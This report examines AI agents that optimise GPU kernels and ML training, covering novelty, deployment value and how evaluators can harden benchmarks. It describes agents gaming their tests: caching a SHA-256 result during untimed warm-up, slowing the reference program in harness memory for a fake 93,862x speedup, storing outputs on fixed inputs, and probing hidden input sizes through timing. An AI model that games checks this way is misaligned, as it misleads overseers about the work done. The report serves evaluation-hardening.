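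Li and colleagues also tested whether agents can learn from earlier tasks. Each model wrote down lessons from one completed task in each area, then attempted 19 other tasks with access to those lessons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's notes included a trick it called "semantic mocking". One of the later tasks was to speed up SHA-256, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint. Gemini's program computed the fingerprint during the untimed warm-up, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Its best-of-3 score on the task rose by 0.620, although the program computed SHA-256 no faster than before. Gemini's best-of-3 score rose by an average of only 0.003 across all 19 tasks, and without this exploit the average would have fallen by about 0.03.

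Other lessons were useful. DeepSeek V4 Pro's notes focused on checking the rules and undoing failed changes. None of its attempts with the notes scored zero, compared with 13 of 57 without them.

### More novel than medal winners

Bhushan and colleagues used ten competitions from MLE-bench. Their stronger model, GPT-5, made eight runs per competition in AIDE, each limited to eight hours and ten working solutions. To measure historical novelty, their software searched between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks per competition for those closest to the agent's solution. GPT-5 then rated how much the solution differed from those notebooks on a scale from 0 to 4.

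| Source of the solutions | Average historical novelty |
|---|---|
| Humans, bronze medal | 0.29 |
| Humans, silver medal | 0.52 |
| Humans, gold medal | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B in AIDE | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 in AIDE | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

The last row gives the novelty rating for solutions that have nothing to do with the task. GPT-5's solutions scored well below that, but almost twice as high as the gold medallists' solutions. Yet only 17 of GPT-5's 80 runs (21.25%) reached medal level.

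This comparison doesn't show that novelty hurts performance. Bhushan and colleagues included only human notebooks that had won medals but counted all of GPT-5's runs, so the humans were bound to score higher. The notebooks also date from after the competitions, when the competitors could study everyone else's solutions, so it is unsurprising that they stayed close to what others had done. Among the humans, more novel solutions won better medals. The novelty ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-5 agreed well with human raters on psychological novelty (a correlation of 0.73) but may not judge historical novelty equally well.

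The runs are better evidence that the agents could not turn unusual ideas into good results. Bhushan and colleagues found 92 solutions that ranked in both the most novel fifth and the lowest-scoring fifth. The agent went on to refine the idea in 87% of these cases, but the median improvement was zero. In a competition on cassava leaf diseases, GPT-5 reached the maximum novelty rating and then got the same accuracy six times in a row. However, GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the best agents of late 2026 win medals in more than three quarters of competitions.

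One study finds agents more novel than gold medallists and the other finds them almost never novel, mostly because the two define novelty differently. A solution can be unlike every notebook for a competition and still consist entirely of techniques that any practitioner knows. Bhushan and colleagues would rate it as historically novel, while Li and colleagues would probably class it as a composition. Bhushan and colleagues also average a graded rating over every working solution, including the bad ones. Li and colleagues make a yes-or-no judgement about the highest-scoring attempt, so an unusual idea counts only if it also works well.

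### Inventing and tuning

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reward invention. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent must improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimizer (the rule for updating a model's weights during training) or the loss function. The agent may change only that component and must keep the model within a size limit. It also gets the code for at least three strong human methods, including the best one the researchers could reproduce, so it is unlikely to beat them by copying a known method. The benchmark tests every submission in at least three settings and combines the results with a geometric mean, so failure in one setting lowers the score sharply.

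On a scale from 0 to 100, the best human methods average 42.6. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. Opus 4.6 beat the human methods in two of the 12 areas, robotics (45.6 against 41.7) and optimization and theory (50.1 against 41.3). The agents could test their ideas only three times before submitting, far fewer times than a human researcher normally would, so these scores may understate what the agents could achieve.

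Lyu and colleagues also compared two prompts, one asking for a new method and the other for the best result through engineering. The weaker models scored higher with the engineering prompt, especially after several rounds, whereas Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same with both. Lyu and colleagues conclude that agents find tuning easier than invention, but these results support that only for the weaker models.

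Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been given and presented the result as new. Genuinely new components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why these should help. The two strongest models may have done much the same thing under both prompts, so their equal scores don't prove that they invent as well as they tune.

More searching did not solve the problem. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro used evolutionary search with access to its scores in two of three settings. Those scores held steady or improved, but its score in the third, hidden setting fell.

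### METR's kernel study of 2025

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025) was an early look at novelty in kernels. METR removed 45 flawed problems from KernelBench and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent made up to 300 attempts per problem and kept the fastest correct kernel. If no attempt beat the PyTorch program, METR counted the problem as a 1× speedup.

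OpenAI's o3-mini achieved a geometric mean speedup of 1.81×, and taking the best kernel from any of the models raised it to 2.01×. KernelBench's original results were only 1.05× by the same measure, mainly because they used much less search and prompting. METR acknowledged that the PyTorch baseline was naive and the tolerance loose, so the objections to KernelBench's baseline and correctness check apply here too.

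Even so, METR calculated that the search would pay for itself on a program that would otherwise run for at least 27 hours on an H100. A 1.81× speedup cuts 27 hours to about 15, and the 12 GPU hours saved cover the cost of the search. Hiring a human specialist, who may charge thousands of dollars per kernel, makes sense only for programs that run much longer.

The agents' kernels were useful, but METR found that they were never as novel or sophisticated as the best open-source kernels by experts, such as FlashAttention 2. The agents also failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints. METR thought it unlikely that a similar agent could ever write such kernels. It also estimated that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years optimising each model architecture, around 100,000 times the resources its agents used.

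METR's verdict on speed is out of date, since an attention kernel by Cursor and NVIDIA's agents beat FlashInfer's human-optimised one in April 2026. It is unclear whether its verdict on novelty still holds, because nobody has published a comparable assessment of whether such kernels contain new ideas.

### Training-speed records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a better place to look for new methods because it starts from a strong program. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 GPUs until its prediction error falls to a fixed level. Each record builds on the code of the previous one. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and made training 31× faster, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

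METR (2026), with help from Claude Code, classified these records by where their main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a speedup of 6.7×, ideas adapted from existing work 3.0×, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6×. On a logarithmic scale, which is the natural choice because speedups multiply, the three groups account for a little over half, about a third, and about a seventh of the progress, respectively. One contestant gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch feature.

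New ideas became more common as the known ones ran out. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account of progress in 2025, notes that many of the latest improvements had not appeared outside the project.

Four records credit an AI agent together with a human. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate and their ideas as imported or adapted, but adds that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. It is unknown how much the humans guided these agents or how many attempts failed. METR also mentions speedups that agents found in nanochat, another small training project, but treats them as anecdotes.

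A newer track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks of work on this track by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, and people intervened about 100 times. Opus reduced the number of steps to 2,930, beating a human record of 2,990.

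The agents set this record by combining and tuning methods that people had published. Claude found one important method, a variant of the Muon optimizer, in a public code submission, and only after the researchers had restarted the agent. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This is the most direct evidence that the agents struggled to invent new methods, although human researchers' new ideas often fail too.

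In August, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with 18 models and no internet access. Its paper, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 runs, each on eight H200 GPUs. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record had fallen to 2,600. A result counted only if the average of eight training runs passed a strict statistical test.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
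|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

These are each model's best runs, and Prime Intellect gave promising runs more time, so a typical run would do worse. Still, Fable 5 worked for almost nine days without seeing the human records and beat the human record as it stood in May. GPT-5.5 did worse in August than in May, when it could read other people's submissions, reaching 3,234 steps compared with 2,950. It also had much less time in August, so losing access to the submissions explains only part of the difference.

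According to Prime Intellect, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones. Almost every model found the same ideas. The strong models stood out by repeating borderline tests, removing components that had stopped helping, and retrying failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. Those combinations may have been unknown before, so careful tuning can produce new knowledge without a new method.

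The speedruns show that agents can beat human records, at least for a time, but they don't contradict the finding that agents rarely invent methods. This evidence does not cover the stronger models released since August.

### Does usefulness require novelty?

The evidence suggests that an agent can be useful in practice even if it only applies known techniques. Imported and adapted ideas produced most of the 31× speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun, and METR's kernels, which used no new methods, recovered their cost after little more than a day of use. Most engineering consists of applying known methods well, and many programs have never been optimized this way.

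An agent can add less when others have already done more of this work. A research group that runs plain PyTorch can gain a lot from standard fusion. A company that has spent five engineer-years on its kernels has already used the standard techniques, so an agent could improve the kernels only by tuning those techniques better than the specialists did or by finding something new.

An invention's immediate speedup can also understate its value. The Muon optimizer began as a single record in the speedrun, and developers later used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. By contrast, most tuned settings are useful only for the program they were tuned on. But METR warns that some of the speedrun's tricks probably work only at small scale.

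Whether agents can invent new methods matters more for forecasts of AI research. Agents that can only apply known methods should make fast progress at first, then slow down as they run out of published ideas, unless people keep supplying new ones. The speedrun's history fits this pattern, and Prime Intellect observed in May that its agents needed new human records to keep improving. Such agents could still speed up research considerably, because researchers spend much of their time implementing and testing ideas.

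These benchmarks do not show that models cannot have new ideas. Most of the tasks did not require one, and an agent that gets a full score with an inverted index has no reason to look further. MLS-Bench and Prime Intellect's novelty test did call for new ideas, but they used models from the first half of 2026. There is already evidence of new ideas in mathematics, where a known technique cannot settle an open problem by itself. Bhushan and colleagues cite OpenAI's August 2026 report that an internal model had made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

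## What benchmark gains are worth in deployed systems

A company that serves a language model wants its GPUs to answer more requests per hour, and has little reason to care whether a kernel contains a new idea. Even a kernel that runs twice as fast may hardly increase the number of requests the GPUs answer.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a program saves time only in that part. Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds and one kernel accounts for 10 of them. Doubling the kernel's speed saves 5 milliseconds, so the program takes 95 and runs about 5% faster. In general, if a kernel takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

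overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl.

| Kernel's share of running time | Kernel 2× faster | Kernel 10× faster | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05× | 1.10× | 1.11× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2.00× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 5.26× | 10.00× |

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that Google's system of that name, which improves programs by evolutionary search, found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used to train Gemini models. This made the kernels 23% faster on average and cut training time by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that those kernels took only about 5% of the training time. Google measured both gains on its own chips. For a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, a 1% saving is still worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

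The formula assumes that the parts of a program run one after another, but when a model is spread over several GPUs, they often exchange results while they compute. If a kernel finishes sooner but the next step still has to wait for a transfer, the user gains nothing. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that a kernel 1.5× faster on one GPU can even slow the whole model down.

The savings from a faster kernel also have to cover the cost of deploying it. If a company spends $1 million a year on GPUs for a service, making the service 5% faster saves roughly $50,000 a year. If it spends $20,000, the saving is about $1,000, which could be the cost of a day or two of an engineer's time to review the kernel and connect it to the serving software.

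Extra memory use can also cancel a gain. A serving program keeps data in GPU memory for every conversation it is handling, so a kernel that needs more memory, as some of GPT-5.5's did in KernelBench-Verified, leaves room for fewer conversations.

Custom kernels also need maintenance, because the standard software keeps changing. Oliaro and colleagues tracked the production programs they used as baselines and found that the speed of the median model drifted by 1% to 9% over four months. A company that replaces a standard kernel with its own has to keep testing it against new releases, and a 5% advantage may not last long.

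### Putting the kernels back into whole models

Oliaro and colleagues, at the data company Snowflake and several universities, built their benchmark to measure how much of a kernel's speedup remains in a complete model. Its 384 tasks come from 47 model designs, including language models, image generators, speech models and robot controllers. They are 108 single operations, 155 fused operations, 74 whole layers and the 47 complete models. The benchmark compares each kernel with the one that production software such as vLLM already uses, so an agent cannot score well just by beating plain PyTorch.

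The researchers also checked that their baseline models were not slow. In most categories, the baselines ran about as fast as the production software. They were faster for linear attention (1.45×), an alternative to ordinary attention that needs less computation, and for recommendation models (1.51×).

Five agents then tried to speed up 132 operations and layers from 11 of the models on NVIDIA's B200. They were Dr. Kernel, Claude Code, Codex, and two more elaborate systems, KDA and AKO, that produced successful entries in a 2026 kernel-writing contest. The experiment used 6,900 agent-hours, and Claude Code, KDA and AKO typically spent 6 to 12 hours on each kernel.

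Oliaro and colleagues put every correct kernel that was at least as fast as the production one into the 11 models and ran the models on realistic requests. If the new kernels crashed a model or badly corrupted its output, the researchers removed the faulty ones and tried again.

| Agent | Speedup, single operations | Speedup, whole layers | Models correct with all kernels | Models correct after removals | End-to-end speedup |
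|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 1.84× | 6.48× | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15× |
| KDA | 1.64× | 3.05× | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13× |
| Claude Code | 1.81× | 4.74× | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09× |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93× | 0.97× | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0.98× |
| Codex | 1.62× | 2.92× | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96× |

The end-to-end speedup covers only the models that gave correct output after the removals. Amdahl's law probably explains much of the drop from 6.48× to 1.15×, since the kernel-level average counts a rarely used operation as much as one that takes half the running time. The removals explain another part, because the models lose the speedup from each removed kernel. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

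Speedups were largest where the rewritten kernels took up most of the running time. The best were 2.2× on YOLOv10, which detects objects in images, 1.7× on OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures, and 1.5× on a language model with linear attention. In language model serving, the agents' kernels ran within 6% of the speed of heavily tuned production kernels.

Most of the failures came from conflicts between the kernels and the software around them. Some kernels for embedding layers, which turn words into numbers, called C++ code that torch.compile could not analyse. Others fixed the batch size, although it varies between requests. These conflicts, and crashes on tensor shapes that the isolated test never produced, account for 86% of the removals with a known cause. A few sets of kernels passed every isolated test but still ruined the output, including one that made the image generator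 FLUX produce only textures.

Some kernels that worked alone also failed when combined. When Oliaro and colleagues ran the agents' layers on top of the same agents' smaller kernels, 26 of 71 winning layers gave wrong results, including 13 of Codex's 18. Claude Code's version of one part of YOLOv10 stayed correct, but its speedup fell from 30.3× to 7.2×.

The agents produced 80 correct winning layers instead of 45 when they built the larger kernels on top of their own finished smaller ones. AKO's end-to-end speedup rose from 1.15× to 1.25×, the highest in the study, and Codex's rose from 0.96× to 1.10×. But across both ways of working, only 22 of 110 attempts to put all of an agent's winning kernels into a model gave correct output.

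That 20% is a poor estimate of what an engineer with an agent could achieve. The agents got their feedback from the isolated test, while an engineer would run the whole model, see the crash and send the kernel back for repair. The figure is better evidence of how reliable the isolated test is, since all of these kernels had passed it.

Oliaro and colleagues also conclude that kernel-level scores rank agents wrongly. Claude Code did at least as well as KDA on single operations, fused operations and layers, but KDA's overall score was about three times as high (1.11 against 0.35), although both use the same Claude model. That gap overstates the practical difference. The overall score multiplies speedup, correctness and the share of working models, so a broken model lowers it twice. An agent that changed nothing would score about 1.0, higher than eight of the ten sets of kernels in the study.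 A sensible user would keep the production kernels wherever the new ones fail, and would then get a speedup of up to 1.09× from Claude Code and 1.13× from KDA.

### Agents that edit the serving software

An agent can also work on the serving program directly and see the effect of its changes on the whole system. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 54 past improvements to vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program. Each agent got the code as it was before the improvement, a description of the bottleneck, one H100 and two hours. The researchers then compared its patch with the human developers' patch.

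To count as a success, a patch had to come within 5% of the human patch's speed or beat it, usually measured by the time until the first word of an answer appears. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, also had to judge that the agent had worked on the right part of the code.

| Agent and model | vLLM (39 tasks) | SGLang (15 tasks) | Both (54 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 12 | 23 |
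| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| TRAE with GPT-5 | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Of the four agents, Claude Code had the highest success rate on vLLM (46%) and the lowest on SGLang (27%), while TRAE with GPT-5 had the lowest on vLLM (18%) and the highest on SGLang (87%). The gaps are probably too large to be chance, although SGLang had only 15 tasks. Nangia and colleagues point to the agents' habits, since Claude Code usually looked for its own solution and the others tended to arrive at the human developers' solution. Over all 54 tasks, the four agents are within three successes of each other.

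In 98 of the 216 attempts, the agent worked on the right code but didn't make it fast enough. This was the most common failure, and 85 attempts succeeded. Nangia and colleagues conclude that agents understand the problem but cannot carry out the solution. However, the task description had already told the agents which bottleneck to address, so finding the right code shows only limited understanding.

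In one successful attempt, TRAE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised throughput by 21% without writing a faster kernel. It moved some tensor reshaping out of the code that calls the attention kernel, which reduced the CPU's work. The human developers had made the same change. An agent that sees only an isolated kernel cannot find this kind of improvement.

Another 15 attempts matched the human patch's speed by changing unrelated code. Nangia and colleagues call these lucky wins and don't count them as successes. That seems too strict for an operator who only wants a faster service, as long as the answers stay correct. But one of the 15, a patch for the language model Bamba-9B, hard-coded tensor sizes in a layer, and the model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 32% to 0%. Judged on speed alone, this patch would have counted as equal to the human one. In all 85 successes, accuracy stayed within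 the permitted range.

The success rates may be too high for other reasons. The improvements are public, so the models may have seen them during training. If the human patch gained less than 5%, a patch that changes nothing also comes within 5% of it, although Nangia and colleagues selected changes with a measurable effect. The tasks leave out improvements that touched more than ten files, so they don't test larger redesigns.

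The results are also old, since both models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since then. Nangia and colleagues also tested three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7, and none produced a working improvement. MiniMax-M2.1 repeatedly described plans but never ran a command, which is better evidence of its limits as an agent than of its knowledge of GPUs.

### Kernels written by agents in production

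Several companies now report using kernels written by AI agents in their own systems. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that writes kernels for many of the company's production recommendation models. These kernels run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on Meta's own accelerators. The agent uses notes on each chip, which let it write kernels even for designs absent from its language model's training data. Useful kernels are easier to find for new hardware because few specialists have worked on it. The agent also solved all 250 KernelBench problems, but the deployment is better evidence that its kernels are good enough to use.

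According to a summary by the software company ZenML (2026), LinkedIn's agents write and tune kernels for Liger Kernel, its open-source collection for training language models. LinkedIn reports that the new kernels ran 1.9× to 3.2× faster and that it saved 64.7% of GPU hours on real training jobs, equivalent to a speedup of about 2.8×. Part of the saving came from torch.compile, which engineers can switch on without any agent, so the share due to the new kernels is unclear. People still review the agents' work connecting kernels to models.

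The evidence so far from Databricks, a data and AI company, concerns single kernels. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (September 2026), Li, Khudia and Jin report kernels 1.8× to 5.2× faster than the best available in vLLM. They measured the speedups themselves, for parts of the language model Qwen 3.5 122B on the B200 GPU. They give no speedup for the whole model and do not say that the kernels are in production. They check the kernels automatically, using methods that include hidden tests and repeated timing, and mention no human review.

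The one kernel described in detail gained less than the headline range. It updates the memory of a linear-attention layer each time the model produces a token. The standard version takes 0.025 milliseconds and the fastest new one takes 0.018. The best speedup for any input shape was 1.6×. If a model runs this kernel 40 times per token and needs 10 milliseconds for each token, the new kernel would save 0.28 milliseconds, or about 3%. The agent reached 1.6× by writing a version for one shape, so the serving program also has to choose the right version for each request.

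Together AI rents out GPUs and serves open models, and it measures gains in tokens per GPU, which is closer to what its customers pay for. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company launched its Together Compiler on 4 November 2026. Agents propose and test hundreds of kernels in a single run. Based on its own benchmarks, the company claims up to 3.7× more tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X.

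By Amdahl's law, a 3.7× gain means that the replaced parts used at least 73% of the original running time, even if the new kernels took no time at all. The agents therefore either improved most of the system or started from software that was poorly tuned for this chip. Either would be useful to a customer, but a well-tuned system would have less to gain.

An engineer at Together AI must approve every change before it reaches production, however well it did in tests. Cross notes that the company has not published how this review works. The requirement limits the damage from a wrong kernel, but the company can use only as many kernels as its engineers have time to review. Databricks' engineers describe a similar limit, though their checks are automatic. Kernels are easy to draft, but their system advances only as fast as it can check them.

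Agents may avoid the limit that Amdahl's law places on gains from faster kernels by rewriting more than the kernels. SyFI (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, describes VibeServe, a team of agents that writes a complete serving program for one model, one type of hardware and one kind of workload. Its programs matched vLLM and SGLang on a common setup that people had already optimised heavily, and were 1.69× to 6.27× faster elsewhere. These are research results, and a program written for a single workload needs new work whenever the workload changes. AMD's *GEAK v4* takes a related approach with existing software. Its agent looks for bottlenecks in a running vLLM or SGLang system, tunes the kernels and tests the result on that system.

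These reports make it very likely that AI-written kernels save some companies real money. The reports are weaker evidence of how much a typical user would save, because the companies measured their own gains, chose which results to publish, and have products to sell or engineers to recruit.

### Code that people would accept

Even a fast, correct kernel has to become part of a code base that other people maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, grades an agent's change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In Anthropic's November comparison, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. This suggests that even a leading model's code often needs more work after it runs. Kernel benchmarks don't measure this work, since an unreadable kernel gets the same score as a clear one. But FrontierCode covers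 software changes in general, and a company may accept an ugly kernel if it is fast enough and separate from the rest of the code.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's staff gave them in daily work, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

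Serving code is the category closest to kernels, but it presumably also includes scheduling requests and managing memory, so the success rate for kernels alone could be higher or lower than 25%. An agent fitting a kernel into a serving system also often lacks the quick automatic test it has when writing one. The 25% counts only tasks that the agents finished unaided, so a draft that an engineer can repair in half an hour would count as a failure, although it may save most of an afternoon.

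## How evaluators can test whether a gain is robust

An evaluator can check a reported gain by testing its assumptions one at a time, starting with the tests that take the least work. A kernel that returns wrong answers or runs slower than the user's existing code is not worth putting into a whole program.

| Step | Premise it tests |
|---|---|
| 1. Time the program a practitioner would run | The baseline is realistic |
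| 2. Measure how many faults the correctness check catches | The output is correct |
| 3. Keep the timer and the reference out of the submission's reach | The harness measured the intended work |
| 4. Control the clock and caches, repeat the runs and compare the outputs | The harness measured the intended work, and the gain is not noise |
| 5. Measure correctness and speed on settings the agent has not seen | The gain holds beyond the measured conditions |
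| 6. Report the average attempt beside the best one | Selection has not inflated the score |
| 7. Try problems newer than the model | The ability carries over to new problems |
| 8. Run the whole program with the new kernel | The gain matters in a real system |

Someone who needs one fast kernel can skip step 7, which matters only for claims about the agent's ability.

### The baseline and the correctness check

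The evaluator should choose the baseline before seeing any results. A simple rule is to time every program a practitioner might use and take the fastest one for each problem. HPCAgent-Bench (Budanaz and colleagues, October 2026) does this for scientific computing kernels, with ordinary C, C parallelised by a compiler, and compiled Python as the candidates. In a PyTorch comparison, settings such as TF32 must be the same for the baseline and the agent's program.

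Evaluators also need to test the correctness check itself. They can plant faults in correct kernels to measure how many faults the check misses, and run it on other correct kernels to measure how many it wrongly rejects. They need both figures because a check that rejects every kernel would catch every fault.

Budanaz and colleagues used a method that took less work, altering the kernels' correct outputs in 17 ways. Their check accepted at most 2.1% of the wrong outputs for simple loops and 7.0% for scientific kernels. This method tests only the tolerance, since altered outputs can't show whether the test inputs would trigger a fault in the code.

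Their tolerance depends on the computation. If each output is a sum of ℓ numbers, the absolute tolerance is at least

ε × √ℓ × (largest value in the reference output)

where ε is the relative rounding step of the number format, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. Some rounding errors go up and others go down, so the total error grows with √ℓ and not with ℓ. A sum of 4,096 numbers may be off by about 8 × 10⁻⁶ of the largest value, 64 times as much as a single operation.

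A newer version of the check also limits the error of the output as a whole. For 32-bit numbers, the root of the summed squared errors must not exceed 0.1% of the root of the summed squares of the reference output. This limit would catch a kernel that returns only zeros for a very long softmax. Each zero would pass the benchmark's basic tolerance of 10⁻⁵ because the correct values are smaller than that, but the error of the whole output would be 100%. With this limit, the check accepted at most 3.2% of the altered outputs for scientific kernels.

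Budanaz and colleagues also looked for tasks that a program can pass while ignoring its input. They found 18 among the tasks they had adopted from other benchmarks. Fourteen of these are KernelBench problems on which such a program still passes KernelBench-Verified's stricter check.

### Isolating the timer and the reference

A program can raise its speedup by appearing faster or by slowing the baseline down. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that they told to cheat on KernelBench. The agent searched the running harness's memory for the reference program and made that program do useless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The harness reported a speedup of 93,862×.

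Running the two programs in separate processes prevents this. The harness should also save its own copies of the timing functions before it loads the submission, and wait for all GPU work to finish before it stops the clock. Instructions not to cheat do not replace these safeguards. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* includes such instructions in its prompts but does not count them as enforcement.

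Each timed run needs new input values. When Budanaz and colleagues experimented with fixed inputs, a program by the open model Qwen3.8-27B stored its result and scored 5,309×, compared with 20× on new inputs.

*KernelGenBench* tests whether the submitted kernel contributes to the program's output. It runs the program once normally and once with the kernel replaced by one that does nothing. If the outputs are identical, the kernel was not needed. Evaluators using this method should clear the output memory between runs, since leftover results could make a kernel that was needed look unused.

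### Repeated runs, clock speed and caches

In January 2026, an agent run by the company Wafer produced a kernel for a linear layer followed by dropout and softmax, with a measured speedup of 104×. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) explains that the kernel requested 256 bytes more on-chip memory than AMD's MI300X has. The driver software let it run anyway, and it returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds. This output passed the correctness check because the correct values were around 6 × 10⁻⁵ and the tolerance was 10⁻³.

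The hardware limit exposes the error. The matrix multiplication alone needs about 69 billion operations, so the kernel would have had to perform 3.4 quadrillion a second. That is about 20 times the chip's peak rate for 32-bit numbers. (Wafer says 1,000 times, which looks like a slip, but either is impossible.)

Wafer then added a determinism check, which runs a kernel several times on the same input and requires identical outputs. It catches this kernel because the contents of the extra memory change between runs. But the check can also reject some legitimate kernels, whose threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, because the order affects the rounding. Budanaz and colleagues therefore allow differences of up to 30 times the expected rounding error.

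Timing also depends on the state of the GPU. Its clock speed changes with temperature and load, so NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* locks the clock. The benchmark also clears the L2 cache, a fast store for recently used data, before each timed run. Otherwise a kernel that runs 100 times on the same small tensor would read its data from the cache from the second run on. In a real network, though, the previous layer may have just written the data to the cache, so clearing it is not always more realistic. Evaluators should match the cache state to the intended use and time both programs under the same conditions.

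Budanaz and colleagues count a speedup only if a statistical test finds the new program's times consistently lower than the baseline's. A slowdown has to pass the same test, and unclear cases count as 1× (no change). The rule changed only 215 of 8,764 results, but it matters more for small gains. Budanaz and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of four other benchmarks, in which only 6.11% of the programs labelled as fast were significantly faster than the originals over 30 runs. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats checking that a gain is reproducible as part of the agent's job.

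### Held-out settings

The held-out test has to measure speed as well as correctness. Gallego classed nine kernels as tuned to the measured settings. All nine gave correct outputs on the held-out setting, so a correctness test would have passed them, but eight were slower there than the kernel the search had started from.

The property that the evaluator varies also matters. Number formats and standard hash lengths come from short public lists, so an agent can write a branch for every entry without knowing which one the test uses. In Gallego's experiment, one model wrote a branch for the hash length of a well-known standard unprompted. Hiding one entry of a short list therefore reveals little, and the evaluator might as well test them all.

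Hidden settings work better when there are too many possibilities to list, as with the statistical distribution of the data. Gallego proves that if no single setting is likely to come up, a program gains almost nothing by recognising particular ones. Tensor sizes are also practically unlimited, but models predict that a test will use powers of two. Gallego's tests exposed two kernels by using sizes of 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two.

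Evaluators must also hide the rule that generates the test inputs. One task in HPCAgent-Bench asks for the first number in a list above a threshold. Agents could read a generator that always placed the only such number between 40% and 70% of the way through the list. Twelve of 36 final programs searched that stretch first, which gives a wrong answer if there is an earlier match. The judge now uses a different generator that agents cannot read and that always includes an earlier match.

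Evaluators can also use a new machine as a held-out test. Budanaz and colleagues moved programs for simple loops from an AMD chip to an NVIDIA one. They report that 99% of the C programs stayed correct, but that figure excludes the 29% that contained code specific to one type of processor. If those count as failures, about 70% worked.

### How feedback reveals a hidden test

An agent can learn about a hidden test from feedback, without seeing the test itself. Suppose it submits a kernel in each of ten rounds and learns only whether the kernel beat the previous best. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of feedback, and each could lead the agent to a different program. Among so many programs, some will score well on the test by luck, and the feedback steers the agent towards them.

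Gallego calculates how far the measured score could exceed the true one. If the agent receives k bits of feedback (one per yes-or-no answer) from N randomly chosen settings, then with 95% probability the excess is at most

√( ((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 2N )

as a fraction of the full range of scores. Ten answers from three settings give 1.33, which is more than the whole range and so guarantees nothing. Limiting the excess to 0.1 would take about 530 settings. Gallego's harness returned a full-precision speed for each setting in every round, or 1,920 bits in total, which would require about 67,000 settings. It typically used three.

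This is a worst case, and agents won't necessarily come close to it. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments hardly overfitted, though they had thousands of validation examples.

A single reported number can also directly reveal a hidden value. One agent in HPCAgent-Bench tried to learn the size of the hidden inputs by submitting a program that paused for a time calculated from that size. It could have worked out the size from the reported speedup. The trick gained it nothing because the search scores and the final grade use inputs from different secret seeds. The final test leaks no information that can be exploited as long as nobody uses its result to choose or improve the submission.

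### Separating the model, the agent software and the language

A speedup results from the combination of a model, the software that steers it and a programming language. Budanaz and colleagues compared these combinations by changing one part at a time while keeping the kernels and limits the same. They tested three open models, Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B.

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
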